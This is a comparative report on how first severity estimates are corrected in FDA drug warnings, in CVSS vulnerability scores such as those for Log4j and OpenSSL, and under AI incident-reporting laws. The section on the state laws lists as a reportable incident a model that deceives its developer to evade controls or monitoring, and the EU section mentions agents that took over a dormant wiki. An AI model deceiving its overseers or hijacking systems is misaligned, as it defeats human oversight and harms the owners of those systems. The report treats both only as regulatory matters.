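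More reports of either kind couldn't have separated the effects of the drug from those of quitting, so the FDA required a trial that could. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) gave 8,144 smokers varenicline, bupropion (another stop-smoking drug), nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, and followed them for 12 more. About half had a history of psychiatric illness. The trial, known as EAGLES, counted moderate and severe psychiatric events of many kinds.

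| Share with a psychiatric event | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric history | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Among people without a psychiatric history, varenicline users had fewer events than those on placebo. Among people with a psychiatric history, the event rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline, with an interval from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. EAGLES therefore ruled out a large increase in risk, but not a small one among people with a psychiatric history. Its 8,144 participants were too few to compare suicides.

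On 16 December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning but kept a less prominent one about psychiatric side effects. The boxed warning had been in place for almost seven and a half years and may have led to deaths, because any smokers it deterred from taking varenicline had a lower chance of quitting. In EAGLES, about a third of people on varenicline had stopped smoking by the end of treatment, compared with just under a quarter of those on patches and an eighth of those on placebo.

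### GLP-1 drugs: a warning inherited from other medicines

The weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound had a warning about suicidal thoughts from the day the FDA approved them. They belong to a class called GLP-1 receptor agonists, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. According to FDA (2026), the warning was based on reports about a variety of older weight-loss medicines, not on evidence about these drugs. GLP-1 drugs for diabetes had no such warning, even when they contained the same substance. Semaglutide, for example, had the warning when sold as Wegovy but not when sold as Ozempic.

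In July 2023, regulators in Europe and the United States began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking GLP-1 drugs. Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024) later found a disproportionality signal for semaglutide and suicidal thoughts in the World Health Organization's database, with a reporting odds ratio of 1.45 (interval 1.18 to 1.77). That would pass EMA's statistical test. But the drugs were already famous, and the data ran to August 2023, when the investigations were in the news, so publicity may have prompted some of the reports.

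In January 2024, the FDA published preliminary findings of no link. It couldn't rule out a small risk because individual trials contained so few cases, according to Deccan Herald's *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026). PRAC concluded in April 2024 that the evidence didn't support a causal link and closed its review.

The FDA then combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 had taken a GLP-1 drug. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. It also compared insurance records for about 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug and 1.08 million who had started a different type of diabetes drug. The GLP-1 group had no higher risk of intentional self-harm, even among people who also had obesity.

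On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning. The two analyses compensate for some of each other's weaknesses. Random assignment makes the trial comparisons fair, but weight-loss trials have often excluded people with recent serious psychiatric problems. The insurance records cover a broader group, but only people with diabetes, and they miss suicidal thoughts that nobody told a doctor about. The FDA still advises patients to report new or worsening depression or suicidal thoughts.

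This review took two and a half years from the first announcement, far less than varenicline's. Dozens of relevant trials already existed, so the FDA didn't have to wait for a new one. The original warning had been in place much longer, since Saxenda's approval in 2014. The procedure hadn't required anyone to check by a set date whether a precaution borrowed from older drugs also applied to the newer ones.

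### Did the antidepressant warning do harm?

The warning about antidepressants for young people has been bitterly disputed. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that the drugs increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In 2007 it extended the warning to young adults up to age 24.

The evidence for the risk came from randomised trials. *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, 2006) pooled 24 trials with about 4,600 patients. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. Bridge, Iyengar and colleagues (2007) added further trials and found a smaller difference, equal to one extra young person with suicidal thoughts or an attempt for every 143 treated. Among those with major depression,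 one in ten improved because of the drug.

Critics of the warning accept that result but argue that scaring people away from treatment did more harm. Gibbons, Brown and colleagues (2007) found that prescriptions for young people fell by about 22% in the United States and the Netherlands after regulators' warnings, and that the US youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), using records from 11 US health plans, estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% compared with the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, their measure of suicide attempts, rose by 22%, but completed suicides did not change detectably.

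Defenders of the warning answer that the timing doesn't fit. US suicides rose in 2004, but much of the fall in prescribing came after the boxed warning that October, and youth suicides fell in 2005. In Britain, prescribing fell sharply after regulators advised against most of these drugs for under-18s in 2003, but Wheeler, Gunnell and colleagues (2008) found no accompanying change in suicide or self-harm. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) also objected to the measure Lu and colleagues had used, because many poisonings are accidental and many suicide attempts involve other methods. Other national data showed no increase in self-harm among young people.

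Literature reviews from the two sides disagree about the warning. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) judged it justified, because randomised trials are better evidence of cause than trends in whole populations. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) selected the 11 studies that they considered strong enough to show changes from an existing trend. These studies suggested that doctor's visits for depression, diagnoses and treatment fell after the warnings, while poisonings and suicides rose. Soumerai and colleagues recommended replacing the boxed warning with a less prominent one.

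The trials show what happens when a young person takes an antidepressant, but they are too small and too short to measure deaths. Population studies that do measure deaths can't separate the warning's effect from the effects of news coverage and everything else that changed in the same years. The evidence that prescribing and diagnosis fell is much stronger than the evidence that more young people died as a result.

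In the threshold rule p > C/L, C is the cost of acting on an alert, which includes more than printing a new label. If a warning causes some patients to go without a treatment that works, C also includes the benefit they lose. The FDA could estimate p from trials before it issued the warning, but it could learn this part of C only afterwards. Even with twenty years of data, researchers haven't agreed on a figure, partly because the warning reached the whole country at once and left no comparable group without it.

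## Software vulnerability scores and their corrections

Software developers sometimes correct the severity rating of a flaw within days, whereas drug regulators can take years to correct a warning. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation raised a rating from 3.7 to 9.0 on a ten-point scale two days after publishing it. In October 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced an upcoming fix for a critical flaw, then downgraded the flaw a week later. Several organisations may rate the same flaw, and none can overrule the others, so one may correct its rating while another still shows the old one.

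### Who names a flaw and who scores it

A CVE is the public identifier of a known software vulnerability. The CVE Program, which the nonprofit MITRE runs with US government funding, authorises hundreds of "numbering authorities" to assign these identifiers. *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches* (Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) lists software vendors, free software developers, security organisations and government agencies among these authorities. MITRE assigns the identifier when a flaw falls outside the other authorities' areas.

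The identifier doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is, so most organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a severity scale from 0 to 10 maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Organisation | What it adds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering authority | Identifier, description and often a score | Its own record and score |
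| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A score and a list of affected products, in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | Its own score and list |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Since 2024, scores for some records whose numbering authority gave none | Its own additions |
| Organisation that uses the software | A private score adjusted to its own systems | Its private score |

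The *National Vulnerability Database* (NVD) shows scores side by side. In November 2024 NIST announced on its NVD page that it would also import data from "Authorized Data Publishers" such as CISA, so a reader may find two or three scores for one flaw.

Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* explains that the vendor or originator calculates a vulnerability's main score, called the "base" score, which "once set, is not expected to change". FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* says this score reflects characteristics of the flaw that stay constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst case. But the first people to score a flaw may not know what it allows an attacker to do.

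### The formula

A scorer produces a CVSS 3.1 base score by answering eight multiple-choice questions. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) gives the number that each answer stands for.

| Metric | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
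| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special preparation or knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

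Scope has no number of its own, but it selects which version of the formula applies. If it is changed, the values for low and high privileges also rise to 0.68 and 0.5. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the answers as follows:

loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

With scope unchanged:

impact = 6.42 × loss

score = impact + exploitability

With scope changed:

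impact = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The score is 0 if there is no impact, and it can't exceed 10. The last step is to round the score up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

These constants come from expert judgement rather than from damage that flaws had caused. Mell and colleagues describe how members of the group that maintains CVSS labelled a set of real flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the labels. The specification doesn't explain why one term is raised to the fifteenth power. To test the equation, Mell and colleagues asked 12 experts from the group to compare 66 combinations of answers, which cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. The formula's scores were on average 0.13 points,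 and at most 0.40 points, from the nearest set of scores that agreed with the experts' combined judgement. The formula therefore matches expert opinion closely, but the study didn't compare that opinion with real losses.

### Log4j's second flaw

Many Java programs use a component called Log4j to record events. In December 2021, its developers at Apache fixed a flaw, CVE-2021-44228, that scored the maximum of 10.0. The fix was incomplete in some unusual configurations, and on 14 December Apache published the remaining problem as CVE-2021-45046. At first, this second flaw appeared to let an attacker disrupt the program only to a limited extent. Security researchers then found that it could also leak information and let an attacker run code.

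Both ratings assumed a network attack that needed no privileges and no help from a user. They also agreed that the attack was complex.

| | First rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | High | High |
| Scope | Unchanged | Changed |
| Confidentiality loss | None | High |
| Integrity loss | None | High |
| Availability loss | Low | High |
| Combined loss | 0.22 | 0.915 |
| Impact | 1.41 | 6.05 |
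| Exploitability | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Impact + exploitability | 3.63 | 8.27 |
| Multiplied by 1.08 | Not applicable | 8.93 |
| Score after rounding up | 3.7 (Low) | 9.0 (Critical) |

The exploitability term didn't change, so the whole increase came from what an attacker could achieve. Most of it came from the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which would have raised the score to 8.1 even with scope unchanged. The change of scope brought the score to 8.93, which CVSS rounds up to 9.0, the lowest Critical score. Ordinary rounding would have given 8.9, and the flaw would have stayed High.

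Apache also confusingly labelled the first rating "Moderate", although its security team's own scale puts a score of 3.7 in the Low band. The scale is supposed to reflect the worst possible case across all types of computer, but the first score was still low because Apache could only rate the worst case that anyone had found.

Apache had reason to suspect that the score would rise, because the flaw remained after an incomplete fix for one that scored 10.0. A worst-case rule like the one for Japan's tsunami warnings would give the remaining flaw the original's score until someone showed that it was milder. However, days later researchers found a third flaw in the same part of Log4j, CVE-2021-45105, which could only make a program crash. It scored 5.9, so starting at 10.0 would have overstated its severity.

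Apache's higher score took several days to reach the national database. *Log4j Vulnerability CVE-2021-45046 Now a Critical 9.0* (2021), from the security company Mend, dates the new score to 16 December, while SolarWinds' *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability* dates NIST's change to 21 December. NIST had initially given the same answers as Apache, according to the change log in NIST's *CVE-2021-45046*. If both dates are right, anyone relying on NIST's score would have seen a Low rating for five days after Apache had declared the flaw critical. Installing version 2.16.0 fixed the problem whatever its rating, so the harm from the low score fell on people who delayed the update because of it.

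Apache's security page documents the revision well. It keeps the old score beside the new one, with the answers behind each and the reason for the change. It also lists protective measures that Apache had earlier recommended and now calls "discredited". Someone who had followed that advice might have thought they were protected. Apache also retracted a statement about which configurations were vulnerable, but the NVD's description still contained it more than a year later.

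### OpenSSL's critical flaw that became high

OpenSSL's developers give advance notice of security fixes because Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, caught many organisations unprepared in 2014. Ullrich (2022), in *Upcoming Critical OpenSSL Vulnerability*, explains that they now announce updates about a week ahead. They publish the highest severity among the flaws being fixed but not the technical details, which attackers could use before a fix is available.

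An auditor had privately reported the flaw, CVE-2022-3602, on 17 October 2022. On 25 October the project announced that a critical fix would come out on 1 November. The notice gave system administrators a week to find where they were using OpenSSL 3.0, the only affected series. An expert quoted by eSecurity Planet recommended doing so, and Ullrich published a list of the OpenSSL versions in more than 25 operating systems.

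Some preparation was more disruptive. On the day of the announcement, developers of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, proposed delaying their next release, as Red Hat's *Bug 2137661* (2022) records. They postponed it to 15 November. Fedora Magazine's *Fedora Linux 37 update* describes the decision as based on "imperfect information" and says everyone might later think "wow, that was not worth delaying the release". Fedora's program manager explained in the comments that installed systems could receive the fix later, but the installation images would contain the flaw forever. Publishing those images was hard to undo, so waiting made sense even if the critical rating was doubtful.

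On 1 November OpenSSL released the fix and rated the flaw High. OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022) explains the rating. The project's policy reserves "Critical" for flaws where running an attacker's code is "considered likely in common situations". Organisations given advance details tested the flaw during the week and found that it had no harmful effect on some Linux systems. Many modern systems also have protections that would usually turn an attack into a crash. OpenSSL couldn't rule out code execution everywhere, because others compile its software for many different systems, but it no longer considered this likely.

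The organisations that used the week's notice to prepare also supplied the evidence for the downgrade. Outsiders planned for a critical flaw for a week and learned of the downgrade only when the technical details came out.

The Register's *OpenSSL downgrades horror bug after week of panic, hype* and Synack's *OpenSSL vulnerabilities are closer to heartburn than Heartbleed* show the tone of some reactions. Infosecurity Magazine called the flaws "less severe than anticipated". Sophos, a security company, still told customers to install the fix "with as much urgency as you can muster", and OpenSSL advised users to update as soon as possible. These headlines don't show whether the episode made anyone slower to respond to OpenSSL's next warning.

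OpenSSL doesn't assign CVSS scores, so NIST calculated one. Its first score was 9.8, and it lowered this to 7.5 on 4 November, three days after OpenSSL's downgrade, according to a copy of the NVD's change log in *CVE-2022-3602* (2022). CISA added the same answers in May 2025. The 7.5 score matches OpenSSL's "High" label, but with no loss of confidentiality or integrity, it means that the flaw can only cause a crash, whereas OpenSSL had said that code execution was unlikely but possible. A CVSS base score can't express that likelihood, so NIST had to choose either a crash or code execution as the worst case.

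The entry's description now mentions that advance notices called the flaw critical and explains why the rating fell. A reader who finds an old headline can use the entry to work out what happened.

### Why scorers disagree

New evidence explains the Log4j and OpenSSL revisions, but people also score the same evidence differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this in an online survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work. They first interviewed three experienced scorers and ran a trial with 18 more. The trial participants found rating ten flaws in a row exhausting, so the researchers planned to give each person in the main survey four written descriptions of common kinds of flaw.

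Participants disagreed most about the attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for well-known types of flaw. Changing one of these answers can move a flaw into another severity level. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without help from a user, with high losses of all three kinds and unchanged scope, scores 9.8. If the scorer decides that the attacker must be on a neighbouring network, or that a user must take part, the score drops to 8.8 and the severity from Critical to High.

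Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity level. Each person rated several flaws, so the share of ratings that changed could be much lower. If everyone rated four flaws, and each rating was equally likely to change, about one in four ratings would have to change to produce this result. That is still a lot for the same person rating identical descriptions.

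The study probably overstates how often scorers disagree in general, because its designers chose metrics and types of flaw that experts had found troublesome. But an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi (2015), which used an older version of CVSS and flaws chosen mostly at random from the NVD, still found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from the official ones.

Better training might not help much. Wunder and colleagues found that problems with the metrics mattered more than a scorer's experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of the participants had never read. Even some experts in the group that designed CVSS couldn't agree on scope. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

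#### Vendors and the national database

Miranda and colleagues compared the scores in the NVD with those from numbering authorities. In 2023 both had scored 13,982 flaws, and they gave at least one different answer for 10,001 of them, or 71.5%, up from 52% in 2020. This rate makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a single mismatch among the eight answers behind each score counts as a difference. If they agreed on each answer 85% of the time, independently of the others, they would still differ on at least one answer for about 73% of flaws.

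NIST's scores tend to be higher. Numbering authorities rated the attack as complex, which lowers the score, in about 18% of cases, while NIST did so in only 5%. Miranda and colleagues attribute such differences largely to context, because a vendor knows how a flawed component works inside its own product, while NIST assumes the worst setting. For example, NIST gave a flaw in a widely used compression library 9.8, while the Linux distributor SUSE judged the attack to be complex and gave it 8.1. NIST gave the Ghost vulnerability of 2015 a score of 10.0, while Siemens, whose product didn't call the vulnerable function itself but might include customer-added components that did, gave it 5.5.

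In these cases, both scores may be right because they rate the flaw in different places. But a vendor has an interest in a low score, and the overall pattern would look much the same if some vendors were understating their flaws. Drug regulators deal with this conflict by barring companies from downgrading a patient's report. The CVE system publishes both scores and lets users choose between them.

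NIST also measures how closely each numbering authority's answers match its own. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025* (2025) covers 33 flaws with eight answers each. NIST agreed with 140 of the 264 answers (53%), which puts the software maker Artica in the lowest of three grades, "Reference". The middle grade, "Contributor", starts at 70%, and the highest, "Provider", starts at 95%. NIST gives a short reason for many of the mismatches, for example that its analyst found a way to attack over a network.

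Such a report lets a vendor see where its scoring differs from NIST's. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/09/2026* (2026), for instance, includes a flaw for which Wordfence, a WordPress security company, rated two losses as low and one as none, while NIST rated all three as high. But the percentage measures agreement with NIST, which can be wrong. A vendor that scores flaws correctly because it knows its product well could therefore get a poor grade.

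### Disputed and rejected entries

The CVE Program marks a CVE entry as "disputed" when someone, often the software's developer, disagrees that it describes a real vulnerability. A disputed entry keeps its identifier and may keep its score. The program marks an entry as "rejected" when it withdraws it, commonly because the entry duplicated another one or further investigation found no vulnerability. A rejected entry's identifier stays on the list so that people who come across it can see that it no longer counts.

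It can be hard to get a vulnerability entry withdrawn, as a case involving curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, shows. In 2019 its developers fixed a bug in the setting for how long curl waits before trying again. The bug could make curl wait for less time than the user asked, but only if the user asked for a wait of weeks or more. In August 2023 somebody obtained an identifier for it, CVE-2020-19909, and NIST scored it 9.8. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, protested that it was not a security problem. NIST lowered the score to 3.3, and MITRE marked the entry as disputed but did not reject it.

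The developers couldn't withdraw the entry themselves because MITRE had assigned it. If developers could reject any entry, they could hide real flaws, and the people who reported those flaws would have no protection. The system is slow to reject entries because wrongly rejecting one may leave users exposed, whereas keeping a doubtful one mostly wastes their time.

The wasted time can add up, though. Companies run automatic scanners that compare their software with lists of CVEs, and a score of 9.8 may trigger urgent alerts at thousands of companies. A correction at NIST doesn't automatically change every commercial database that copied the score. The curl project became a numbering authority in January 2024, which gives it control over new entries about its own software. That should prevent similar mistakes, but the developers now make the first judgement about flaws in their own software.

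### Separating severity from exploitation

Attackers don't necessarily use a severe flaw. CVSS base scores measure only severity, and FIRST warns against using them to measure risk. Many companies do so anyway, according to research that Wunder and colleagues cite. Two other sources provide information about risk that the base scores leave out.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates it every day from data such as published attack code and observed attacks. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2021-45046* (2021) gives Log4j's second flaw a probability of 94%, higher than that of 99.95% of other flaws. The CVSS base score still rates the attack as complex, but attackers will often attempt a complex attack if the flaw is valuable enough.

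EPSS resembles the p in the threshold rule p > C/L, but a company can't use it directly as p. EPSS estimates the probability that anyone will exploit the flaw anywhere, which is much higher than the probability of an attack on one particular company. It is also least informative when a flaw is new and there is little published information and no observed attack to learn from, which is when a company most needs a provisional severity estimate.

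CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, started in November 2021, lists flaws for which the agency has reliable evidence of attacks. An entry is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it can come late. The vulnerability database GCVE dates CISA's listing of Log4j's second flaw to 1 May 2023, over 16 months after Apache rated it critical. A company that waited for the listing before fixing the flaw would have been unprotected throughout that period. Attackers may have exploited the flaw long before it was listed without leaving evidence that CISA considered good enough.

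CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, makes the distinction between severity and exploitation more visible. The label "CVSS-B" marks a score based only on the flaw itself, and "CVSS-BT" marks one that also accounts for threats. FIRST (2023) sets the threat and environmental metrics to their most severe values by default, so a flaw with no information about attacks gets the same score as one under attack. Evidence that nobody has exploited the flaw can lower the score, but if nobody enters the threat information, the score remains at its worst-case value.

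The new version also dropped scope, one of the metrics that Wunder's participants found difficult, and instead scores harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. It removed "report confidence" as well, a metric that let CVSS 3.1 scorers multiply the base score by 0.92 if reports of a flaw were unconfirmed, turning a 9.0 into an 8.3. This adjustment for uncertainty was misleading because users couldn't tell from the number alone whether 8.3 meant a well-understood flaw or a poorly documented one that might be worse. Removing the metric avoids that confusion, but the score no longer reflects how confident the scorer is.

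### The US database in 2026

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE and gave each one its own severity score, even if the numbering authority had already supplied one. The workload grew too fast. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that the first quarter of 2026 was nearly a third higher than the same quarter of 2025. NIST analysed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024.

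On 15 April 2026 NIST introduced new rules.

| Task | Before | Since 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing new entries | All, in principle | Only those that meet priority criteria |
| Scoring entries that already have a score | Always | Only in exceptional cases or on request |
| Rechecking entries that someone has modified | Always | Only if NIST knows of a change that materially affects its analysis |
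| Backlog from before March 2026 | Waiting for analysis | "Not Scheduled" |

NIST still lists every CVE and gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, a separate score or a recheck, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that this applies to high-impact flaws that NIST has left unscheduled. NIST hasn't promised a deadline for these requests.

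For many flaws, the vendor's first score is now likely to be the only public one. In 2023 NIST would have answered at least one scoring question differently for about seven in ten of the flaws that a numbering authority had scored. Most such disagreements will no longer be visible, which could make the scores look more consistent without making them more accurate. The change matters less for OpenSSL, which doesn't issue CVSS scores, because NIST can still supply one if the flaw meets its criteria. But the rule on rechecking could delay corrections like NIST's 2022 correction for the OpenSSL flaw, because somebody first has to notice that a change is important.

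AI has added to the load, but it's unclear by how much because NIST's announcement doesn't break down submissions by how people found the flaws. When OpenSSL fixed a dozen flaws in January 2026, the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all of them. The same month, curl announced that it would end its cash rewards for reporting flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Genuine discoveries add work because each needs an identifier and a score, and bad reports take up the time of the developers who would otherwise provide these.

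AI might also do some of the scoring. Miranda and colleagues trained a language model called CVSS-BERT to predict each answer from a flaw's written description, much as other projects use language models to rate AI incidents. It scored above 90% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken predictions. NIST is developing automated systems too. But a model trained on past scores will learn their biases. It would probably have given Log4j the same 3.7 that Apache first did if the description mentioned only a limited disruption.

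## What AI incident laws require in first and later reports

AI incident laws deal mainly with when a company has to report. They are newer than the rules that drug regulators and the organisations that score software flaws have for changing a first severity rating. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted a reporting duty for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

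| Regime | What triggers a report | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed deadline |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
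| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An optional amended report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | Probably an optional amended report, as in California |

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, defines a critical safety incident exactly as the other two states do.

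### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

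A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was responsible, and within ten days at most. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

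Article 73 requires the reporting period to take account of severity, but the fixed limits reflect urgency more than severity, since a company has ten days to report a death and only two to report a power failure. The two-day limit also depends on whether the damage is irreversible, which a company may not know in two days. If an AI system shuts down part of an electricity grid, engineers may need a week to find out. A cautious company would report anyway, while another could argue that it didn't yet know of a serious incident.

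Under Article 73, a provider may submit an incomplete first report to meet the deadline and a complete one afterwards. The provider must also investigate without delay and assess the risk from the incident. It must not alter the system in a way that might hide the cause until it has informed the authorities.

Article 73 sets no separate deadline for the complete report and contains no procedure for correcting or withdrawing a report. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. Under EU product safety law, these can include taking a product off the market. The authority may therefore have to act on an incomplete report, and the company has no obligation to tell it promptly if the incident turns out to be milder than first reported.

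#### When the duty applies

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed much of the AI Act but not Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

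Reporting under Article 73 doesn't seem to be mandatory for anyone before December 2027, although the Omnibus isn't explicit about this. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a company whose high-risk system runs on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the relevant information to the authority in the company's home country.

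The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and accepted comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued it.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

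A different part of the AI Act is already in force for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't define this phrase in days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does.

| Type of incident | First report under the code |
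|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies report the harm, the people affected and the chain of events to the best of their knowledge. While the incident is unresolved, they update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. For an incident that took five months to resolve, a company would file a first report, about five updates and a final report.

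This is the closest any of these regimes comes to a revision procedure. An early mistake should surface within a month, because the company has to report again even if it thinks nothing has changed. But the code doesn't require the company to say which earlier statements an update replaces or why, so the AI Office would have to compare the versions itself. Japan's tsunami bulletins, by contrast, mark each changed forecast as a revision.

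The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies more willing to report before they know who was at fault. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incomplete information is one of the grounds for a fine. A company could respond by leaving uncertain estimates out of its first report.

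Some incidents don't fit the code's categories. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any. A Commission spokesperson said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take, a requirement that doesn't address the severity estimate.

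Sources also disagree on whether the duty covers models still in internal testing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, cep argues that it doesn't, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach.

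The Commission can also ask companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a news report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. A regulator can use such questions to correct an underestimate, but only if it already suspects one.

### California, New York and Illinois

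The three state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
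- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. In an analysis of the bill, California Assembly staff instead described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

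The first report contains very little about severity. A developer has to explain why an incident is above the threshold, but not how far above. The report also gives the date, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena describe the content that the state laws require as "little more than the date of the event and a brief summary".

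Under the law's one-sentence clause on later reports, a developer that discovers more information after its initial report "may file an amended report" (quoted from the legal publisher Counsel Stack's copy of the law). The developer may therefore revise its first report upward or downward, or leave it uncorrected. If it reports that one person was hurt and later learns that 30 were, this clause doesn't require it to report the higher number.

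Making corrections optional could also distort the record. A company has an obvious reason to report that an incident was milder than it first thought, and much less reason to report that it was worse. Even if first estimates were too high as often as too low, the amended reports could be mainly downgrades. Drug companies, by contrast, must report both kinds of change within 15 days.

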